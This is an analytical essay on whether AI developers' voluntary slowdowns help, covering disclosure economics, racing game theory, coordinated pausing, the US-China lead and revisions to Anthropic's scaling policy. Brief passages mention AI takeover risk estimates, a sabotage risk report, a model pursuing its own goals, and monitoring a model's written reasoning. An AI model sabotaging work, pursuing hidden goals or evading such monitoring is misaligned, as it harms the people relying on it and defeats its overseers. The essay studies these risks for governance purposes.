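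Economists have a reason to expect companies to disclose information voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, sceptical listeners force almost everyone to disclose, a result called unraveling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists two of these conditions, that disclosure costs nothing and that the audience knows the sender has the information. The sender must also be able to prove any true claim.

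Imagine five developers that have delayed their models for safety by 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 weeks. Outsiders think better of a company the longer it waited, and each company can prove its number. If all five say nothing, outsiders can only assume the average, six weeks. The companies that waited nine and twelve weeks deserve more credit than that, so they publish their numbers. Outsiders now lower their estimate for the companies that are still silent, and the process repeats:

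| Delays of the silent companies, in weeks | What outsiders assume about each | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 6 | The 9-week and 12-week companies |
| 0, 3, 6 | 3 | The 6-week company |
| 0, 3 | 1.5 | The 3-week company |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |

By the end, only the company that never slowed down is silent, and everyone can infer from its silence that it didn't. If real slowdowns worked like this, slowing down quietly would be foolish, because the company would bear the losses from the delay and the public would still assume that it had raced.

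Outsiders can't check the number of weeks. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. The blogger still believes the date moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But if a company that never slowed can claim a twelve-week delay as easily as one that did, outsiders will discount both claims. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that several economists have found unraveling fails when the audience can verify only part of the information.

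Outsiders also don't know whether a silent company has anything to report. Its tests may have found no danger, or it may not have run them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises earlier work in which unraveling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none. A developer can publish a worrying test result, but it can't easily prove that it isn't withholding a worse one.

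Speaking also has drawbacks, such as helping rivals or inviting ridicule. Suppose these harm a company as much as losing the goodwill that four weeks of delay would earn. The 6-week company would then get two weeks of credit by speaking and three by staying silent, so it stays silent. Only the 9-week and 12-week companies speak, and the company that never slowed gets three weeks of credit it hasn't earned. The drawbacks have to be fairly large for this to happen. If they were equivalent to losing only one week's worth of goodwill, every company that had slowed at all would still speak. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes the general point that disclosure costs prevent unraveling only if some companies would do worse by speaking than by letting people assume the worst.

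The example also assumes that everyone admires a long delay. Some investors would prefer none, so to them the company with zero weeks of delay has good news to report. Anthropic's statement in August that it would not need a pause on its most capable models would have reassured these investors.

If a developer says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is racing, slowing down quietly or seeing no reason to slow down. Their scepticism alone is unlikely to lead developers that are slowing down quietly to say so.

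### Asking companies what they think

A company can also publish its views on pausing without slowing anything down. A few weeks after the open letter of March 2023, a forum post called *Request to AGI organizations* asked OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to publish theirs. As far as its writers knew, none of the three had responded to the letter. Seven research scientists and engineers at DeepMind had signed it, but probably no research scientists at OpenAI and no employees of Anthropic had.

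The post argued that publishing the companies' views would improve the debate and help outsiders predict what the companies would do. It could also help the companies coordinate. For example, one company might say it would support a pause under certain conditions, or that it would pause if a named rival agreed to. The writers accepted that silence is sometimes best, for instance when openness would spoil an attempt at coordination. In that case, they wanted the company to say that it was keeping quiet for now and when it hoped to say more.

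One commenter doubted that companies would answer honestly, because their leaders would want investors to think they were racing ahead. The leaders would write something to protect their reputations, and once they had published it, they would be more likely to stick to it even if it made no sense. The commenter preferred to ask each company when its work would be dangerous enough for it to pause alone. That question is better because the answer would be a condition that outsiders could later compare with events.

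Others discussed whether publishing risk estimates would drive customers away. If OpenAI published a 10% chance of catastrophe and Meta called such fears overblown, a business might prefer to buy from Meta. Someone replied that Amodei had already publicly given a figure of around 25% without obviously losing business. Another suggestion was that companies publish their estimates at the same time, so none would suffer for going first, although this might raise problems under competition law.

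An individual can deal with a conflict of interest by declaring it. Karnofsky wrote *We're Not Ready* after several people told him it would help if he said explicitly whether he favoured a pause. He opened by disclosing his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, so readers could discount his answer as they saw fit. A company's interest is obvious without a declaration, but readers can't tell how much it has shaped a text that many people had to approve.

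Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for an end to AGI development, accused many leaders of AI companies of lying. They wrote that these leaders say privately that AGI progress should stop "in a saner world", but won't say so publicly because it would hurt their ability to compete. They counted hiding a belief as lying if it predictably misleads others.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance. Another worried that people would mistake real disagreement for secret dishonesty. A third disliked the tone but offered an example from a Senate hearing in May 2023. A senator reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then asked him about jobs. Altman answered about jobs. When a fellow witness said that jobs were not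 Altman's worst fear, Altman said he feared causing significant harm to the world, but he did not mention extinction.

The example shows an executive softening a view he had already published. The only public evidence that leaders privately want AGI progress to stop is Leahy and Gabe's account of conversations that nobody else can check.

The charge has also become dated. By early 2026, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all said they wanted to go more slowly or have more time, according to the forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework.

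There was still no formal commitment in early 2026. The forum post urged the company heads to sign a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so that each would know the others' positions. A commenter said they might refuse even if they agreed with it, because people dislike endorsing things they think will never happen, and because someone who calls for collective restraint while racing looks like a hypocrite. The commenter proposed saying in the statement that the restraint had to be collective, so that signing would commit nobody to act alone.

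Amodei still hasn't said whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first objection disappears if everyone pauses. thezvi has asked him the question and expects that the honest answer is no. Rivals and governments would learn more from either answer than from another general call for caution, and neither answer would reveal anything about Anthropic's models.

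### Telling only a government or an evaluator

A developer can also report a slowdown in confidence. This keeps a dangerous capability from attackers and a gap in the schedule from rivals, and it gives critics no publicity to complain about. It meets the arguments for disclosure only in part:

| Reason to disclose | Telling only a government | Telling only an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can match the slowdown | Only if officials pass on the news or impose the same terms on everyone | Only if the evaluator may report the company's progress to others |
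| Lawmakers and the public learn what insiders believe | Some officials do; the public doesn't | No, unless the evaluator publishes |
| Others can hold the company to its word | Yes, if officials have the expertise and the power to act | The evaluator can check, but may be unable to enforce anything |
| The next slowdown becomes easier | A little, because officials have seen one | A little, because evaluators have seen one |
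| The company owes it to people at risk | Partly, if the government acts to protect them | Hardly at all |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator in a firm to shorten the lag before a rival learns of the firm's progress. This would not help if the evaluator had to keep everything secret, but the evaluator wouldn't have to publish the training method or the test results. A regular statement of roughly how capable the firm's internal models are would remove much of the lag.

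Governments have an advantage because they can impose the same requirements on every company. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. But a government that learns in confidence about a powerful hacking tool may want to use it. Officials may also disclose what they were told. The public knows that OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay Astra because an official mentioned it to Axios.

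Relying on evaluators raises problems of access and independence. Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators access, but thezvi reports that both companies have withheld some of what employees can see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see the training schedule can't confirm that a training run has been rescheduled. Hot Air objects that the AI safety organisations likely to do this work have too many financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The outlet is openly hostile to the company, but its objection matters more when disclosure is confidential, because the public then has only the evaluator's word to rely on.

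## Does a lone slowdown help, or does it hand the lead to someone else?

A slowdown by one company helps most if its rivals slow down too, and it can backfire if they use the time to get ahead. Their choice depends partly on how much they would gain by racing alone, and a small change in that gain can change whether the slowdown helps or backfires.

### Two games with one different number

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs cover everything a company cares about, including profit, influence and avoiding a disaster. If both race, each gets 2. If both slow down, each gets 4. A company that slows down alone gets 1. The two games differ only in what a company gets for racing alone, which is 5 in one and 3 in the other.

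| The company's choice | If the rival races | If the rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down, in either game | 1 | 4 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 3 | 2 | 3 |

If a company gets 5 for racing alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 4 if they both slowed down. In a single round, an announcement doesn't change this even if the rival believes it, because the rival still gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing down.

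When racing alone is worth 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows down. The expected value of slowing down is then 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing down is worth more when *p* is above one half. If a company thinks its rival has a 40% chance of slowing down, it expects 2.4 from racing and 2.2 from slowing down, so it races. If an announcement raises that chance to 60%, it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.8 from slowing down, so it slows down.

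But the rival has to believe the announcement, and a company that plans to race has a reason to make the same one, since it gets 3 rather than 2 if its rival slows down. A slowdown that the rival can see works better than a promise. Once the rival knows that the other company has slowed down, its own best choice in the stag hunt is to slow down too.

Having more rivals makes this harder. Suppose one racing rival is enough to leave the cautious company with 1, and each rival independently has an 80% chance of slowing down. The chance that all of them slow down is 51% with three rivals but only 41% with four, which is below the threshold.

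People in the industry usually describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios used the term in July to describe a race in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That description also fits a stag hunt, because a company that slows down alone gets the worst payoff in both games. Which game the companies are in depends on whether one would still race if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down.

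Commercial evidence can help show how much a company gains by racing while a rival pauses. It gains more if customers who switch to it during a six-week delay never go back, and less if most customers stay with the rival or return when its next model arrives. The company's own risk estimates matter too, because it could suffer from a disaster it causes. The most direct evidence would be whether a company that learned of a rival's credible pause brought its next training run forward or put it off. Rivals may also have different payoffs. If two companies choose only once, one that would prefer to slow down together should still race against one that would race even if the other slowed down.

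Developers face this choice repeatedly, which changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each company slows down until the other races, and then races for good. A company that keeps slowing down gets a payoff of 4 in every round, while one that races gets 5 once and 2 in each round after that. Slowing down is the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least one third. If a company can race secretly for one extra round before its rival notices, that chance has to be at least about 58%.

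Repetition can even make it worthwhile to slow down first. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a company can expect four more rounds after the first. If it slows down alone in the first round, it gets 1 instead of 2. If the rival then slows down too and continues to do so, the company gains 2 in each later round, or an expected total of 8. It should therefore go first if it thinks the rival has more than a one-in-eight chance of following.

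All of this depends on later rounds mattering. A company that expects recursive self-improvement to give the winner a permanent lead has little reason to fear what its rivals will do afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a gentler possibility, in which companies that trust the same outside risk assessments reduce their risks step by step, each responding to the others. The research group considers this very fragile, because one company could restart the race by leaving.

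### How much of a lead a pause uses up

If a company is 12 weeks ahead of its rival and pauses for six, but smaller research projects make up for a third of the lost time, its lead shrinks by four weeks to eight. Three such pauses would use up the whole lead.

Those numbers are close to Anthropic's situation, since Amodei thinks a few months separate the leading US companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking article about his November essay, reports him as writing that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Losing four weeks would erase a third of a 12-week lead over another American company, but only about 15% of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. The one-third recovery is only an assumption. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that continuing smaller research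 would offset some but by no means all of the delay.

Counting the weeks by which pretraining is delayed can overstate the delay to dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that in his group's forecasting model, a six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of those capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new AI model for capabilities research has a larger effect in the forecast. If Anthropic kept to that wait while AI took over AI research, full automation of the research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

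If those forecasts are roughly right, the part of the announcement that made the headlines gave rivals very little advantage and gained very little time. It could still have been worthwhile, because Anthropic finishes the security work that protects the new model's weights before there are any weights to steal. That benefit comes from the order in which the work is done and doesn't depend on slowing the field down.

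A lead also gives a company influence. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices at one company push the others to copy them. He writes that this works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A long pause by one company would therefore use up some of the influence that is supposed to get the others to pause too. thezvi notes Amodei's admission that a company can still do this without being in front, and argues that Anthropic could do it from second or joint first place. If pausing set Anthropic back four weeks, it would hardly have to choose between pausing and keeping its influence.

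### When rivals know how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models how much safety a leader can choose without losing the race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first transformative AI. That AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. Teams may also feel enmity, which measures how much they mind a rival winning safely. At full enmity, they mind it as much as a disaster.

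If every team knows the others' capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. A team that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up could win by taking almost no precautions. At half the enmity, the leader can choose a safety level twice its lead, because the runner-up would rather let a careful rival win than win with a dangerous system of its own.

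More information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have full enmity, and each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. Cutting corners would win a team a few more races, but it would make each victory worth less, and here the loss outweighs the gain. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses full safety only when it is ahead by at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and the average risk rises to about 42%. Most of that risk comes from close races, in which the leader knows it is barely ahead and gives up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

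If a company announces a pause, a follower may learn that the gap between them has narrowed, and both may then cut their safety work.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, hidden progress makes it harder for two firms to stay at a safe speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's teams choose their safety level only once, so information about a rival's capability can only help them decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can speed up if the other does, so information makes cheating less attractive. Their model is the better guide if companies have time to react, and the older model is better if a single training run could decide the race.

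What the company reveals also matters. The 2013 result is about revealing capabilities. A leader that learned its rival had irrevocably chosen full safety could do the same without falling behind. A company would avoid much of the danger if its announcement gave a rival credible evidence of safeguards but revealed little about its position in the race.

### What rivals did in 2026

Google kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker, it launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when it released Gemini 4 Neon. Google said that Neon ranked first on an independent index of coding agents, and thezvi's *AI #196* described the feedback on it as remarkably positive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had expressed support for Amodei's pacing plan in September. Google's releases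 don't necessarily contradict that support, because in both games a company that wants everyone to slow down still does best by racing if it expects the others to race.

The releases don't show that Google took advantage of Anthropic's delay either. All four came before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, and the earliest before Anthropic disclosed it in its prospectus on 26 October. OpenAI also released two models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November before Amodei's announcement.

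Meta didn't promise to slow down. Zuckerberg had already implied in September that the industry didn't need to. Later, after reports that Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, spoke out against handing society over to AI. In the remark UA.News quotes, he didn't say how fast Meta would go.

OpenAI gave the most substantial answer. A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a joint statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News describes a system of tiers in which a company would have to show it could handle the next tier's risks before moving up, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved. Altman and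 Brockman said the industry needed common rules because a cautious company would otherwise lose out to reckless ones. They didn't say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed shared limits eight days earlier, on 22 November. He based them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures, which are on a logarithmic scale and come from tests on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics had appeared below 0.8, and that OpenAI expected more of them at about 0.68 to 0.7. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until they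 had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses. Developers test on different data, for example, and a model that reasons at length becomes more capable without its perplexity improving. That last weakness is serious because a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between the two models, which came out almost three years apart. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, and the rest of the scheme would depend heavily on which ones developers chose.

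A shared limit would also set the leader back more than its followers. If a company that is 12 weeks ahead reaches the limit first and has to wait there for 12 weeks, its rival can catch up without breaking any promise, but can't overtake it while obeying the limit.

Pachocki accepted a smaller disadvantage immediately by publishing scores that, in his words, gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the competitor Anthropic, published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and wrote that he was "responding in kind". He considered the measure an excellent research tool but warned that it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

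Kaplan gave Pachocki's post as his reason, which is unusually good evidence that one company's act caused another's. However, the two companies exchanged information, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up training time.

For the other responses, the order of events is almost the only evidence. Altman and Brockman published within hours of Amodei, but their main proposal resembled one that a colleague of theirs had made the week before. OpenAI was also interested in slowing down before Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September. The day before, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI was dealing with security breaches, resignations and public warnings from former researchers. It was also so short of computing power that it had stopped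 accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

Any of those problems could have made OpenAI more willing to slow down, and the breaches worried Anthropic too. Two companies reacting to the same alarming events that summer may look as if they are reacting to each other. Better evidence that one influenced the other would be an internal schedule that changed after news of a rival's pause, or an executive's testimony under oath about why it changed. Claims that a pause handed a rival the lead need similar evidence. If the rival had planned a launch for months, the fact that it happened during the pause doesn't show that the pause helped.

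### How one pause can become everyone's

*Coordinated pausing*, a paper Alaga and Schuett wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in September 2023, proposes a way to turn a lone pause into a joint one. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. The other developers would be told and would pause in the same way. During the pause, researchers would analyse the danger and put safeguards in place. Work would restart only when it met set safety thresholds.

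The proposal leaves open how dangerous a capability has to be and which models count as similar. Most experts would probably accept the principle. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93% of 51 respondents agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is much harder to make rivals do it, and the four versions of the scheme rely on different kinds of pressure:

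- **Voluntary pausing:** each developer decides for itself, and only public pressure pushes the others to follow.
- **A collective agreement:** developers promise one another in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- **A shared auditor:** one organisation tests the models of several developers, which all agree to pause if any model fails.
- **A legal duty:** the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

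Voluntary pausing came close to a real test in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic did not announce a matching pause. It did stop some of its riskier training, but only because of its own incidents. So OpenAI's public warning was not enough to make Anthropic follow, even in a month when AI break-ins were widely reported.

A collective agreement would work well in a stag hunt, where each company mainly needs to know that the others will join in. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, it would need penalties. Any agreement between competitors also has to stay within antitrust law. A shared auditor could help sustain an agreement because it could warn every developer quickly without publishing its findings. Alaga and Schuett also think using a third party could ease some antitrust concerns.

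A law can change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing is always better by 1, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 1 would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. If regulators caught only half of the companies that broke the rule, the penalty would have to be more than 2. With such a law, companies would not have to trust each other, only to believe that the government would enforce it.

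In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Axios reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, and wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

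The letter showed each company that many people at its rivals would welcome a joint slowdown, though the signatories didn't ask their employers to stop anything. That information is valuable in a stag hunt. The letter is weaker evidence of what the rivals would do, since most signatories don't decide when training starts.

Amodei wants Congress to bind all frontier developers because he thinks one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public even if the others behave well, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His law would apply only to those developers and would let regulators block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he doesn't suggest any figures.

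The AI Futures Project proposed more specific rules a week after the employees' letter. The government could order a temporary stop by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Under a milder rule, at least 70% would go to customers and 25% to safety research that the company had to publish, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. The group also suggested limiting the models companies use for AI research to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors could check these numbers more easily than they could judge whether safety had "improved to match", but a company could meet all of them and still build something dangerous. The rules would bind every American company but would not apply in China.

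### Would China simply catch up?

Amodei's case against a full stop rests partly on his fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Anthropic made this argument at greater length in a paper about the state of the AI race in 2028, saying that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese developers are not far behind in the quality of their models. Amodei also believes that companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

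Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US could slow down without losing its lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He recommends an early pause to allow time to negotiate a deal and to show China that the US is serious.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a modest slowdown is enough, the US can fit it inside its lead and has little reason to risk a full stop. But no American lead is long enough if the work takes a decade. The AI Futures Project illustrates the second view with hypothetical figures. Developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful American regulation that keeps the US ahead of China lowers this to about 40%, which is a large improvement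 but still a terrible risk.

Estimates of the US lead over China suggest that the US could slow down somewhat without losing it. The AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months, and thought that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US in this way.

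ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying only the release of new models would probably preserve the lead and might even widen it, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further, arguing that safety rules would affect the race so little that it isn't clear which country they would help. The essay based its argument on an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which it equated to a lead of one or two years. More recent estimates of the gap between models are shorter, so the essay now looks somewhat overconfident.

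Some critics think Anthropic takes too much for granted about China. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about the rivalry as beyond question. thezvi, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, argues that if China were the only worry, the US would have ways to manage it.

Nobody knows whether Beijing would take a pause as a sign of good faith. The first reaction to Amodei's September plan was discouraging. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had made that reading easier by calling for both cooperation with China and continued limits on chip exports. Beijing might see a pause differently if the US gave something up and demanded nothing in return. But President Trump opposed slowing down, and Kumari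 (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing could therefore hardly take a pause by one American company as a signal from the country.

The arguments about copying also support a lone slowdown less than a joint one. Chinese developers would have less to learn from if every American developer held back its new models, but if only Anthropic did, they could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's.

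## What happened to promises to pause that were made in advance?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it. It still slowed down several times later that year. Other developers have made similar promises, most with conditions that left them largely free to continue development.

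### Why tie your own hands?

A company that promises in advance to pause expects to be tempted to continue. When a model is almost ready and a rival is about to launch, employees who want to wait can point to a rule adopted years earlier when they argue with colleagues who have sales forecasts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for AI safety researchers and others, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company to a mast. The image comes from the story of Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and had orders to ignore him if he begged for release. Anthropic's board, however, could change the policy.

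A promise made early can also be more convincing, because the company accepts a limit before it knows what it will have to give up. It also gives rivals and lawmakers a text to copy. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to make its own teams build safeguards in time and to encourage similar policies elsewhere. It had also hoped that evidence of a dangerous capability would persuade governments to act.

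The promises partly worked. To meet its own rule, Anthropic built software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it turned on stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic and write that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

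A promise to pause is weakest when the company has to stop. Suppose a company would lose $500 million in goodwill by breaking its promise, and a pause costs it $50 million a week. It has a financial reason to keep the promise only if the pause will last less than ten weeks. If a rival catches up and the cost doubles to $100 million a week, the limit falls to five weeks. The promise then guarantees only short, cheap pauses, which a careful company might have made anyway.

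### What the companies promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether a project met these conditions. It has since competed with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it can defend that under the charter by saying that neither was close enough or that neither shared its values.

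Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy had a clearer trigger. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models reached a level whose safeguards it could not meet. According to Williams and Freund, the policy had one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency". Their example is a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

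Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0, in October 2024. It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then add little to that risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into asking the US government to regulate.

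In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The text made no exception for a company whose competitors were reckless, so it was stricter on this point than Anthropic's own policy. But each company set its own threshold, and the commitments were voluntary.

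OpenAI published its exception in advance. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

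Exceptions like these can trigger one another. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may relax its rules. Anthropic could then have cited two competitors with weaker safeguards, instead of one, under version 2.0 of its policy. Outsiders could at least have seen this happening, because OpenAI must announce any adjustment.

The OpenAI framework also required the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that level for Astra, and no other promise described here came as close to forcing a pause.

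### What Anthropic took out in February 2026

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". This requirement applied whatever other developers did, unless the exception applied.

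Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that wording. It instead separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It now recommended that the whole industry protect model weights much more strongly against theft, well enough to resist most attacks by governments. For its own security, Anthropic planned to pursue ambitious "moonshot" research projects.

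Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with less demanding safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend on what rivals do, but when Anthropic can't tell, it now continues by default instead of being cautious.

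Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Removing the threshold two weeks later looks bad. However, also on 10 February, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the policy didn't require one.

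Two kinds of document replaced the pause promise. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets nonbinding public goals for security, alignment and other safety work, and grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. If it goes ahead with high-risk models partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve such a report.

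That last provision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. In Seoul, Anthropic agreed not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its own threshold. Version 3.0 allows it to continue when the risk across the industry is high, as long as it explains why. Anthropic has a partial defence, since Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote at the time that he did not think the company had yet gone ahead with a high-risk system.

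### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains what remains of the promise. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet match their safeguards.

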